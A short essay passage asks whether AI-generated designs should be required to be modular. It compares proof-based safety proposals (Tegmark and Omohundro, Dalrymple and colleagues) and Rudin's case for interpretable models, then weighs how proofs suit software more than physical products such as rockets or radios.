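Nobody seems to have proposed a general rule that AI-generated designs must be modular. The closest proposals are about whether people can check what an AI produces or understand how it reaches a decision.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI systems to supply programs with proofs that the programs meet human requirements. A short, simple program can check a proof that no person could follow. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. Neither proposal requires modular designs, although modules can make a proof easier to find. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, asks for something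 closer to inspection, but of models that make decisions about people rather than of products that an AI designs.

A rule based on proofs would suit business software and the programs that run on AI chips, because it would let a tool merge parts freely as long as the result passed the check. It would help much less with a rocket stage or a radio, where a proof can easily miss side effects, so reviewers would still want boundaries where they could test the physical parts.
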